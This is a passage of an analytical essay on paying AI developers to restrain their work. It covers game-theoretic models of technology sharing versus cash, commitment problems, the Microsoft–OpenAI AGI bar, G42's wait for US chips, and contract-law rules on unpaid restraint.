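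Stafford and Trager also found cases, including the example above, in which money works and technology sharing does not. At a gap of 3, the leader withholds technology, but a cash payment of 3 per period would leave both sides better off than racing. Even a laggard with no hope of winning gains about 2.2 per period by doing research, because the discoveries earn more than they cost. That research lowers the leader's payoff by about 3.7 per period through lost exclusivity and accidents. The laggard's threat to do research therefore never disappears, and the payment stays worthwhile for the leader however wide the gap becomes.

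In that case the leader would give up about as much on average by sharing technology, 3.1 per period. But it would give this up in single transfers worth 8.6 each, and would be strongly tempted to default on every one. Cash is due in smaller amounts, so the leader gains less by withholding any one payment.

Whether money can work thus depends largely on whether a laggard that is far behind would keep researching without a deal. If it would, payments can last, although Stafford and Trager found some cases in which the leader eventually stops paying even though a permanent race follows. If it would drop out, payments tend to break down. Cash also has an advantage over sharing, because as the gap widens, an unexpected event becomes less likely to draw the laggard back into the race.

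A leader may withhold technology for military reasons too. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model transfers of technology with both civilian and military uses from a developed country to a developing one, when both arm themselves. The developed country has reason to block a transfer when the technological gap is large, each country's output is insecure and the developing country has little capacity to absorb advanced technology. Their data on patents and sanctions from 1995 to 2018 support the theory, though patent flows are only a rough measure of the knowledge that passes between countries.

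### Hidden research and hidden discoveries

In the basic model, each side sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relaxed this assumption in two extensions, each with one side unable to see what the other does.

In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. It cannot openly use what it finds, and if it causes an accident, the leader infers that the laggard has been cheating and ends the deal. Under some parameter values, the laggard would gain by cheating, so the leader refuses to share from the start. Under others, particularly when transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are likely or severe, the laggard keeps its promise even though the leader cannot observe its research, because it would rather save the cost of research than spend money on a small chance of winning.

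In the other extension, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery, so it cannot insist on one older discovery for each new one. The leader instead promises one discovery every K periods, and a missed delivery ends the deal. This arrangement can work when the probability and value of discoveries are moderate and each is unlikely to be transformative AI. But an honest leader may have a run of bad luck and be left with nothing to share. The laggard cannot distinguish this from default, so it goes back to racing.

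Stafford and Trager argue that a leader gains little by hiding discoveries, since it can't sell products based on them without revealing them. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy undermines restraint even though a firm earns nothing from hidden capabilities until it deploys them.

### Restart costs, diffusion and other complications

In the Stafford–Trager model, the laggard can return to full-speed research after any number of idle periods without a penalty for having stopped. A real developer loses engineers and working habits while it is idle. Technology sharing would keep the gap in knowledge constant, but the laggard's threat to resume research would still weaken, and the leader would again have reason to stop sharing. Shared technology may slow this decline if the laggard's staff have to work with it, which is a reason to prefer training and joint engineering to finished products.

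The laggard is also assumed to learn only what it discovers or what the leader gives it, but in practice knowledge spreads in other ways. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, describes a consistent pattern of open models catching up with the frontier within months. This makes cash deals more likely to last, because the leader pulls away more slowly. It also makes technology sharing less valuable as compensation, because the laggard gets some of the technology whether or not it keeps to the deal.

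*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause by both sides, taking diffusion into account. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any country's position. The follower starts six months behind and draws 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less to draw on as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up. But both sides' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the later a follower secretly resumed, the faster it would catch up. A follower that resumed at month 24 would need only 5.7 months.

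In that setting, the laggard's threat grows with time. A leader that was paying for restraint would have more reason to continue but less time to respond to cheating. Gan finds that each side needs enough monitoring to deter a secret advance, and that this monitoring eventually costs more than cooperation is worth. Cooperation can last until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible from the beginning. The result applies to a pause that also binds the payer. If the leader keeps developing, as in the Stafford–Trager model, its lead can still grow and its reason to pay can still fade.

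A deal that works only at a gap of exactly 2 also requires both sides to know the gap. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied what happens when states learn about each other's capabilities. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they discover they are close. Public information makes the race safer overall than private information, except when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Disclosing capabilities to set fair compensation could therefore start the race that the compensation was meant to prevent.

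The parties may also have more than one gap to measure. RAND, an American research organisation, models competition over advanced AI with separate gaps in technology quality, deployment and hardware capacity. A leader could share enough knowledge to keep the gap in quality constant while widening the other two.

The model has only two players. If there were a third, the leader could compensate one laggard and still have to race the other, so the first laggard's restraint would be worth less to the leader. The model also assumes there are no courts, which is realistic for rival states but less so for two companies in the same country. If a court could reliably make the leader pay, the laggard would not need to preserve its threat, and money would be enough compensation.

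### Commitment problems under shifting power

Cash payments unravel because of a problem that political scientists first studied to explain wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both of them the losses of war. One answer is that a state whose power is rising can't credibly promise to be as accommodating once it is strong. Its declining rival may attack early because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Fearon stresses that this can happen even if the rival doesn't fear being attacked itself.

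A compensation agreement can fail even if neither side misjudges the other. Fearon argues that before the First World War, Russia might have wished to promise not to press too hard in the Balkans. Austria and Germany would have had no reason to believe the promise, because a stronger Russia would be tempted to break it, whatever its present intentions. Similarly, a laggard that expects the leader to stop paying later may resume development while the leader is still paying in full.

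Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for when such bargains fail. Let B be the total value of everything the two sides have to divide, now and in the future. Let N be what the restrained party could secure today by abandoning the deal, and let M be what the payer could secure on its own next period. Powell's condition can be rearranged so that bargaining fails when

N + δM > B

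Suppose two developers could share profits of $1 billion a year and δ is 0.9, so B is $10 billion. The laggard could secure $5 billion by resuming now. If it waits a year, the leader will be far enough ahead to secure $8 billion without any deal. The leader can offer all of this year's $1 billion, but it can credibly offer only the part of later profits that it could not secure for itself. That part will be worth $2 billion next year, or $1.8 billion today. The total offer of $2.8 billion is well below $5 billion, so the laggard resumes, even though racing destroys some of the profits.

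If the leader grew stronger more slowly and could secure only $5 billion next year, it could credibly offer $5.5 billion, and the laggard would accept. Large, rapid shifts in power make bargains break down. An agreement that also slowed the payer's development would therefore make its promise to pay more believable.

Powell (2004) traced the same mechanism in studies of coups, secessionist civil wars and politicians' efforts to protect policies from their successors. Fearon also suggests a remedy, transferring the sources of power themselves. In the classical European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack. Technology sharing works on the same principle.

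### How much a payer can credibly promise

A payer may default even if the balance of power does not change. When no court will enforce a promise, the payer keeps it only if it would lose more by breaking it than by paying. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003), a study of agreements that the parties enforce themselves, shows that this condition limits the compensation they can credibly promise. Halac (2012) describes the limit as the value of the relationship and examines what happens when the parties do not know that value.

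Suppose again that a payer values restraint at $150 million a quarter and has promised $100 million at the end of each quarter, so it gains $50 million a quarter from the deal. With δ at 0.95, its future gains are worth $950 million on the day a payment falls due. If default would end the deal for good, the payer would lose $950 million to save $100 million, so it pays.

Now suppose the payer's lead has grown and restraint is worth only $104 million a quarter to it. Its future gains shrink to $76 million, less than the $100 million it owes, so it does better to stop paying, even though each quarter of restraint is still worth more than the price. The developer usually can't observe how much the payer values its restraint, so it may not expect the payments to stop.

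Arrears can also lead the payer to stop paying. If it must clear the whole debt to revive the deal, then after ten missed payments it owes $1 billion, which is more than the $950 million the deal is worth to it. It then has no reason to settle, even if it missed the first payments by accident. A developer that waits while arrears build up may therefore cause a default by a payer that would otherwise only have paid late.

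### Budgets and changes of government

A government can default without anyone having decided to break the promise. Powell lists one Congress's inability to bind another among the reasons parties cannot commit to future transfers, along with international anarchy and the absence of the rule of law. Where a legislature votes money a year at a time, a ten-year promise needs ten successful votes. If each has a 95 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that all ten pass is about 60 per cent. The developer might be able to recover the missing money in court, but the court would usually rule long after the developer had to choose whether to resume the restricted work.

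Payments for restraint are also easy to cut because their cost appears in the budget, while their benefit is harm that did not happen. If the restraint works for several years, voters may conclude that the danger was exaggerated.

Patell and Guest (2026) discuss changes of government in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which addresses a different question, how the United States could convince other states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They distinguish a power shift, in which a state's opportunities change, from what they call a type shift, in which its aims change because new officials take over or existing ones change their minds. A promise that would be believable from today's officials may not be if others will have to carry it out.

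An expected change of government can lead the payer to default before the change happens. Suppose a $100 million payment falls due before an election, which is the only threat to the deal, and the deal is worth $950 million to the payer if it survives. The payer then pays only if it thinks the deal has at least a 10.5 per cent chance of surviving. If opponents of the deal are almost certain to win, the chance may be lower than that, and even a government that supports the deal would save money by skipping the last payment before the election. A risk that recurs every quarter discourages payment more, because it also reduces the value of all later quarters. The payer then pays only if the deal has at least about a 70 per cent chance of surviving each quarter.

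Making a promise public is supposed to discourage the payer from breaking it, because doing so would be embarrassing. Patell and Guest doubt that this would restrain an American government much. They are unsure whether voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. They add that if AI brings very rapid economic growth, sums that are large today may look trivial later. That would make compensation easier to afford, but it would also weaken any fixed financial penalty for failing to pay it.

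### Disputes about restraint and the fear of new claimants

A missing payment is easy to prove, but a developer can rarely prove that it has trained no forbidden model anywhere. A payer may therefore withhold money because it honestly suspects a breach. If monitoring raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of quarters and any alarm permanently ended the deal (a "grim trigger"), a deal with a fully compliant developer would last about five years on average.

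A payer that wants to leave the agreement for other reasons can also use suspicion as an excuse. It can accuse the developer of a breach and say it stopped paying in response. The developer may then lose both its compensation and its reputation as a reliable partner, which makes a new deal harder to find.

A payer that is satisfied with one developer may still refuse or abandon a worthwhile deal to avoid attracting claims from others. Suppose a second developer learns of the $100 million payments and demands $60 million a quarter for giving up training runs that it never planned. If the payer can't tell that the threat is empty, and pays, its gain of $50 million a quarter becomes a loss of $10 million. Fearon similarly describes governments that choose a costly war over a concession because conceding would show other states that they are reluctant to fight. Historians sometimes explain the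 American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way.

The first developer may also demand more compensation. According to Fearon, Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Sharing technology with a laggard creates a similar risk if the technology makes the laggard more dangerous, because it can then make more credible threats and demand more.

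The prospect of compensation can encourage development before a deal exists. In the Stafford–Trager example, the leader shares technology with a laggard two discoveries behind for as long as the race lasts, but not with one three behind, which is too weak. A developer that expected such terms would have reason to speed up until it was close enough to be worth compensating.

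## Access in place of money: the Microsoft–OpenAI contract and the UAE chip deals

For at least nineteen months, Microsoft worked under a contract that limited its AI development and gave it rights to OpenAI's technology. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, gave up its Chinese suppliers while it waited for permission to buy advanced American chips. Both companies wanted access to technology, which is better compensation than cash in a fast race, according to Stafford and Trager's model. Both had to wait for some of that access, and neither is known to have broken the restrictions it accepted.

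### What Microsoft gave up and what it received

Microsoft and OpenAI began their partnership in July 2019. GeekWire, a technology news site, reconstructed its history from more than 200 documents, many of them exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option to invest a second billion. In return it received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

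The licence let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access if OpenAI's board decided that the company had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). The contract became public at the trial, and *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition of AGI as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

At first it was easy to see what OpenAI had delivered. In October 2020 Sam Altman texted Musk that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of its language model GPT-3 to use in Microsoft's products (The Verge, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, 2026). Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023. According to Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war*, the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft access to all of OpenAI's technology, including that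 of any company OpenAI bought.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI barred it from pursuing its own AGI research and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told them that "for a company of our scale, that's a big limitation". They do not give the size of the cap.

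It is unclear when either limit began. Goldman and Kahn describe both as already in force when Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024. The limits could date from the original contract, from the investments of 2021 or 2023, or from an amendment in between. The end date of 2030 is a little clearer. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* attributes it to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, and the whole contract was due to expire that year. There is no doubt that the bar existed, since Suleyman has discussed it openly and OpenAI later announced that Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI independently.

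Unlike most parties that accept a restraint, Microsoft also paid the other side, investing about $13 billion in OpenAI. Its access was a return on that investment as well as compensation for accepting the restraint. Nobody outside the two companies can say how much of the access Microsoft would have received if it had not been restrained.

The partnership also limited Microsoft's own AI work, though no clause required this. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. He called this "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported from the trial. Bill Gates had argued in 2019 that Microsoft should develop AI itself.

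The restraint was commercial and did nothing to make AI development slower or safer. While Microsoft held back, its data centres trained OpenAI's models. OpenAI gained some protection against an investor that could see its technology and had the money to copy it. The case is therefore evidence about how a company behaves when it depends on a rival for access, but not about whether developers would keep a safety agreement.

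### How access fell short

The best-known dispute concerned o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 that works through a chain of reasoning before it answers. During a video call that autumn, Suleyman asked OpenAI's staff to explain how it worked. According to The Information, he was annoyed that OpenAI had not given Microsoft documentation of how it had programmed the model to reason. That account rests on one person who was present and two Microsoft employees briefed by others. The Decoder adds that Suleyman complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its contractual obligations, and took the complaint to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer.

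OpenAI may have given Microsoft much less than it expected without breaching their contract. Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly lacks the know-how to fully leverage OpenAI's tech* cites an unnamed source who said that OpenAI did not have to share a product until it was finished, and that the intellectual property it owed Microsoft did not include details of products and user interfaces. The source said OpenAI could therefore share something "as late as possible", so that Microsoft could still announce it on the same day but would struggle to build the same product on top of it.

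In 2025 the two companies also quarrelled over Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools that OpenAI planned to buy for a reported $3 billion. The 2023 agreement would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. Microsoft owns a competing product, GitHub Copilot, and Windsurf's chief executive reportedly did not want Microsoft to have the technology. Windows Central reported that Microsoft was willing to make an exception, but none was needed because the purchase fell through that July. Here OpenAI wanted to change a clear term of the contract, whereas in the dispute over o1 the two sides disagreed about what the contract required.

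The AGI clause put all of Microsoft's access at risk. The 2019 definition let OpenAI's board decide whether AGI had been reached, and the board had an interest in the answer. In 2023 the companies added a second test, "Sufficient AGI", which OpenAI would meet once its technology was capable of generating the maximum profits its investors were entitled to, even if it had not yet generated them. Microsoft's maximum was then $92 billion, and Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation. This gave Microsoft some protection, but in 2025 Altman was suggesting that AGI was within sight, while Nadella dismissed such talk as hype and proposed 10 per cent annual growth in the world economy as the real test.

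If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2026 and the bar on Microsoft had lasted until 2030, Microsoft would have gone four years without OpenAI's new technology or the right to develop its own. A party that accepts a restraint in exchange for access should therefore insist that the restraint end when the access does. It is not known whether Microsoft's contract had such a term.

### The difficulty of proving that access was withheld

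Withheld access is harder to prove than a missed payment. Microsoft had received o1 but could not prove that OpenAI had held back the knowledge needed to reproduce it. Only OpenAI knew which documents existed, who had written them and when they were ready to share.

Microsoft may also have lacked the skill to use what OpenAI gave it. The source who spoke to Windows Central said Microsoft kept asking OpenAI to explain the technology to its employees and did not know what questions to ask. If Microsoft's engineers could not rebuild a model, the reason might have been gaps in OpenAI's documents or in the engineers' skill, and each company had an interest in blaming the other. Both could be partly true, since a company that has held back from frontier research for years is less able to absorb what it receives.

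A developer also cannot count failures of access the way it can count missed payments. Any delivery may be complete, late or useless, and the developer may not find out which until it tries to build something. It will probably react more slowly than a developer that has not been paid, and it will have a weaker case when it does.

Outsiders can check even less. The FTC, the American competition regulator, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and two similar partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. It noted that all three cloud companies also develop their own AI models. Its staff had access to confidential terms, but the published report is heavily redacted, as Thurrott's *FTC Warns on Big Tech Partnerships with AI Startups* points out. The accounts of o1 and of late sharing come from unnamed people, most of whom probably had a side in the dispute.

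### What Microsoft did while still bound

Microsoft began preparing for independence from OpenAI before the argument about o1. In March 2024 it hired most of the staff of Inflection, the AI company that Suleyman then ran, and paid $650 million for rights to its intellectual property. By that spring it was training a model called MAI-1 with roughly 500 billion parameters, the settings that a model learns in training. GPT-4 had more than a trillion. The Information reported that, for the first time since investing $10 billion in OpenAI, Microsoft was training an in-house model large enough to compete with the best from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

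MAI-1 may not have broken the cap, which applied to computing power rather than parameters. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (fragment of text) the model reads. A model with 500 billion parameters would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 2 trillion tokens and about 3 × 10²⁵ to train on 10 trillion. If the cap had been 10²⁵ operations, only the first run would have complied, although both models would have been the same size. OpenAI is not known to have accused Microsoft of exceeding the cap.

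Microsoft also worked on smaller language models and on image and voice systems, and began to offer other companies' models, including xAI's Grok, to its cloud customers. These efforts reduced what Microsoft would lose if its access to OpenAI's technology deteriorated further. They also kept together a team that could move to frontier research once the bar was gone, which made that research easier to restart.

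Microsoft's strongest response drew on its power over major decisions at OpenAI, which was unrelated to research. Under the 2019 agreement, these decisions needed the approval of investors in proportion to their contributions, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent of the total. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would replace its capped-profit structure, which limited what investors could earn. It needed Microsoft's consent to do so, and a large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of 2025.

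Microsoft withheld its approval. In return for it, Microsoft wanted the AGI clause removed and its rights to OpenAI's technology extended beyond 2030, The Decoder reported, while OpenAI wanted to reduce the 20 per cent of revenue it paid to Microsoft. If the talks failed, Microsoft could keep the existing contract until 2030, while OpenAI would lose the SoftBank money. OpenAI considered accusing Microsoft of breaking competition law, but Axios wrote that this could backfire by bringing closer government oversight of OpenAI itself.

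### The revisions of October 2025 and April 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a memorandum on September 11, 2025, and closed the deal on October 28. The deal allowed OpenAI to restructure, and Microsoft then held a stake of about 27 per cent, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other companies.

A narrower restraint survived. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. The limit now applied only to what Microsoft did with OpenAI's technology, and even there it was loose, since OpenAI described the thresholds as "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

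The new terms also addressed several disputes over access. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The agreement defined research as the confidential methods used to develop models, and gave Microsoft rights to it until the panel confirmed AGI or 2030, whichever came first. That definition covers much of what Suleyman had asked for with o1, but a right to confidential methods still leaves open how soon OpenAI must write them down and how fully it must explain them.

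Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI jointly stated that their intellectual-property relationship "continues unchanged", but they changed it two months later. According to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's revenue payments continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in force. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would violate its contract.

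### Why the bar ended

One explanation is that Microsoft gave up its restraint because OpenAI withheld access it owed. Some of the timing fits. In November 2025 Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft had been working towards self-sufficiency for "the past year or so", which puts the start of that effort close to the argument over o1. In *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, an interview from 2026, he spoke of 15 to 18 months spent resetting the relationship with OpenAI.

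But Microsoft had hired Inflection's staff and begun training MAI-1 well before that argument. It also asked for access to more of OpenAI's technology, and for longer, which it would hardly have done if it thought the access was worthless. Suleyman described the result as "a best-of-both environment", in which Microsoft could pursue its own research and still work closely with OpenAI.

Independence had also become more valuable to Microsoft. In April 2022, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. By March 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, the two companies were competing for the same business customers. As AI became central to Microsoft's products, staying out of frontier research became a greater disadvantage, and even perfect access would have left Microsoft relying on a competitor. *Microsoft gains AGI independence under new deal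 with OpenAI* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that after Microsoft's release from the restriction, Suleyman said the company had to "train frontier models of all scales" with its own data and computing power.

These motives explain why Microsoft wanted to be free of the bar, but it had wanted that for some time before October 2025. The best explanation of the timing is that OpenAI had come to need Microsoft's consent to restructure. The bar ended under the same agreement, on the day the restructuring closed. If OpenAI had been content with its old structure, Microsoft could have gone on complaining about documentation until 2030, with little prospect of proving a breach. Poor access was therefore at most one reason Microsoft used its veto as it did.

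The outcome also weakens the idea that Microsoft got its access in exchange for its restraint, since it has had the access without the general bar since October 2025. A restrained party can evidently keep the compensation and drop the restraint if it holds a veto over something the other party badly needs.

### G42 and the wait for American chips

G42, a company controlled by Abu Dhabi interests, had no veto. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The company had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies. In 2023 the United States began to require licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to the UAE, partly out of concern that the chips or the technology might reach China.

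In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In February 2024 the company said it had sold its Chinese investments. American officials had pressed G42 to cut these ties, but they made no public commitment to supply a given number of chips by a given date. G42 had therefore accepted a restraint in the hope of compensation, and the United States was not yet in default or even late in delivering it.

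Microsoft provided some of the compensation. In April 2024 it invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud and to follow security rules that the two companies had worked out with the US and UAE governments. The chips took longer to arrive, and the first ones went to Microsoft's own operations in the UAE.

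| Date of licence | Recipient | Quantity allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | Microsoft | equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | equivalent of 60,400 more A100 chips |
| November 2025 | G42 | equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips |

Microsoft published the first two figures, and the US Commerce Department published the third. The GB300 is several times as powerful as the A100, which dates from 2020, so G42's licence was the largest of the three in computing power. The licence came 23 months after Xiao announced the break with Chinese suppliers.

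The closest thing to a definite promise dates from May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced a data-centre campus there with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. People familiar with the talks described a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. The November licence covered about a third of G42's share for one year, and it only permitted the purchase of chips up to a set number, without ensuring that they would be installed and running.

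In the meantime, the United States added a demand unrelated to G42's links with China. The Commerce Department reportedly held back licences in the summer and autumn of 2025 until the UAE had firmed up investments in the United States. G42 had already given up its Chinese suppliers, so it could not offer that concession again. A restrained party that carries out its side first, without written terms, is exposed to this kind of renegotiation even if the other party always intends to give something in return.

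G42 was able to continue its research while it waited, because the restraint concerned its suppliers and not the models it could train. In July 2023 it had begun building supercomputers in the United States with Cerebras, a Californian chipmaker, and it used the first of them to train Jais, an Arabic language model. These machines made the wait easier, but they did not give the UAE the domestic computing power its government wanted.

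### Leverage and the cost of resuming

Microsoft had the money, data centres and research team to resume, and a product business that would use whatever the team produced. Even so, Suleyman estimated in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* that the new team would take "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, and told Goldman and Kahn that full self-sufficiency was several years away. The delay was Microsoft's main burden in restarting. A company with less capital, or one that had let its researchers go, would have had to wait longer, and the right to resume might have been almost worthless to it.

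For G42, resuming would have meant going back to Huawei. It would have risked the American licences, the partnership with Microsoft and its work with Cerebras for weaker chips that Huawei could make only in limited numbers. As G42 waited, more of its business came to depend on American suppliers, and the Chinese alternative became less attractive. Staying was probably the better choice even if G42 had only a modest chance of receiving the American chips.

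G42 still had some leverage, because US officials worried about losing the whole region to Chinese suppliers. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that Gulf states would turn to Huawei if the United States refused to sell to them. This worry made a threat by G42 to return to China somewhat credible, even though returning would have hurt the company. But the leverage came more from the UAE's oil wealth and its choice of allies than from G42, so a private developer in a similar position could not have counted on it.

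Microsoft and G42 still depend on their suppliers. Microsoft gets new models only if OpenAI hands them over, and G42 can use the chips that Microsoft operates in the UAE only as long as Microsoft and the American government allow it.

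## What contract law allows a restrained party that has not been paid

G42 had no written promise that a court could enforce, and Microsoft would have struggled to prove that OpenAI had held anything back. A developer with a signed contract and a missed payment is in a stronger position, provided that competition law allows the agreement. But it still needs to know whether it may resume the work it gave up. If it resumes without that right, it becomes the party in breach and may lose money it has already earned. A court will first ask whether the restraint depends on the payment or binds the developer even if it isn't paid.

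### Dependent and independent promises

English courts once treated mutual promises as independent. In Nichols v Raynbred (1615), one man had promised to deliver a cow and the other to pay fifty shillings for it. The court held that the seller could sue for the money without showing that he had delivered the cow. A buyer who never received the cow had to bring his own lawsuit. Under that rule, an unpaid developer would have to keep observing the restraint while it sued for payment.

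Garvin (1998), in *Adequate Assurance of Performance*, traces the change to Lord Mansfield's decision in Kingston v Preston (1773). A silk merchant had agreed to hand over his business to an employee, who was to provide security for the price. The employee did not provide adequate security, and the court held that the merchant did not have to hand over the business.

Modern courts usually presume that promises exchanged for each other are dependent. Under the American version of this rule, section 237 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, one side's remaining duties fall due only if the other side has no serious, uncorrected failure to perform. The Restatement is a summary of case law that courts often follow. Open Casebook's *Breach* reprints section 237 with its official comments.

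The parties can agree that a restraint will survive a failure to pay. Jimerson Firm (2014) reports that a non-compete clause still bound employees of a Florida company, Richland Towers, after the company failed to pay them as their contracts required. The clause described each restriction as independent of every other term, and ruled out using any claim against the company as a defence. A developer that signed such wording would stay bound even if it was not paid, as it would have been under the law of 1615.

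Splitting a bargain into two contracts can have the same effect. Mondaq's *Hampden Superior Court Refuses to Enforce Non-Competition Agreement* contrasts two Massachusetts cases. In one, the buyer of a business who failed to pay royalties could not enforce the seller's promise not to compete. In the other, an employee who had been paid separately for his non-compete was still bound by it after the employer broke the employment agreement. A government that restrained a developer through a licence and promised the money in a separate grant agreement might therefore be able to stop paying without releasing the developer.

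Compensation from an international fund carries a related risk. The Restatement describes a plumbing subcontractor whose monthly pay is due "on condition that Owner shall have paid Contractor therefor". If a court reads this to mean that the subcontractor accepted the risk of the owner's default, he must keep working without pay and commits a breach if he cancels. A developer that agrees to be paid from whatever the fund's members contribute could likewise have to keep observing the restraint if they don't contribute.

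A contract may also leave out the dates of payment. When one side's performance takes time and the other's does not, the side that needs time ordinarily has to perform first. A developer promised $400 million for a year of restraint, with no payment schedule, would probably have to complete the year before the payer owed it anything.

### Material breach and the time allowed to correct it

Even when the promises are dependent, a missed payment releases the developer only if it is serious enough to count as a *material breach*. At first the developer may only suspend its performance, and the payer can still save the contract by paying. If the payer takes too long, the developer may terminate and claim damages for the whole contract.

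In the Restatement's example, a builder putting up a house for $50,000 does not receive a monthly payment of $5,000 and stops work for a week. Stopping does not breach the contract, but he must resume work if the owner pays before it is too late. After a month without payment or explanation, it may be too late, and if so the builder can cancel the contract and sue. If he cancelled when the owner offered the money two days late with compensation for the delay, the builder would be in breach.

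Under section 241, a court deciding whether a failure is material considers how much of the expected benefit the injured party has lost and how well damages can make up for it. It also considers what the defaulting party would forfeit, how likely that party is to fix the failure, and whether it has acted in good faith. If a payer sends $99 million of the $100 million due, the developer can sue for the last million but must still keep to the restraint. A payer that sends nothing and offers no explanation has very probably committed a material breach. No set percentage makes a shortfall material, so a developer that has received $60 million cannot be sure whether it must still keep to the restraint.

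Courts consider a payer's record when deciding whether a missed instalment is a material breach, which would allow the developer to stop observing the restraint. A miss is more serious if the payer has missed earlier instalments or there is evidence that it is short of money. It is less likely to count as material if it comes late in the deal, after the payer has performed much of its side. A court also has less reason to let the developer stop if a third party is holding money for the developer as security.

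How long the payer has to correct a material breach depends mainly on how much delay harms the other side. Under section 242, a seller who delivers publicly traded shares one day late may lose the sale, because their price can move overnight, while a seller of land who is a day late usually does not. A developer would argue that AI resembles the share market. This is persuasive for late chips or model access, which lose value quickly, but less so for late money, since interest can make up for most delays. Courts also allow more time when the parties have a continuing relationship, as they would under a restraint lasting years.

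A developer that waits can lose its right to stop complying. In another of the Restatement's examples, a man buying a plot of land in instalments knows that the seller has failed to pave the streets but pays the first instalment anyway. His payment counts as a promise to pay the rest, and he can claim only for the delay. The developer in the earlier example, which had a $500 million restart cost and stayed in the agreement through four missed payments, would therefore be wise to object in writing each time a payment is missed.

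The developer's position can also weaken once it has finished its own side of the agreement. If the payer then owes only instalments of money that are unrelated to one another, section 243 lets the developer sue only for those already missed. A developer that held back for two years in return for ten annual payments would have nothing left to withhold after the second year, and it might have to sue repeatedly unless the contract made the whole debt fall due on default.

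A developer that lawfully resumes the work it agreed to halt keeps its claim for the arrears, but it may lose them if the payer's breach was not material. It could still claim payment for the quarters in which it held back if a court treated each quarter of restraint and each instalment as a matching pair. The Restatement allows this only if the part performed is worth roughly its share of the price to the other side. Its example is a set of motel signs that count down the miles, where a few signs are of little use without the rest. A payer could likewise argue that nine months of a two-year halt were of little use because the developer then trained the forbidden model.

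American courts have applied these rules to restraints on employees. Delaware Litigation's *Non-Compete Clause Not Enforced Due to Prior Breach of Employer* describes a 2018 case in which a court refused to enforce an employee's non-compete because the company's new owners had changed his bonus terms without justification. The court added that a slight breach might not have freed him. Rainwater, Carroll and Nadel's *Colorado Court of Appeals Decision Underscores How Employer's Prior Breach* describes a Colorado case in which a former executive of a credit-card processing company had taken its clients. The company could not recover damages because it had broken the agreement first, although the restraint was otherwise enforceable.

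### The right to demand assurance

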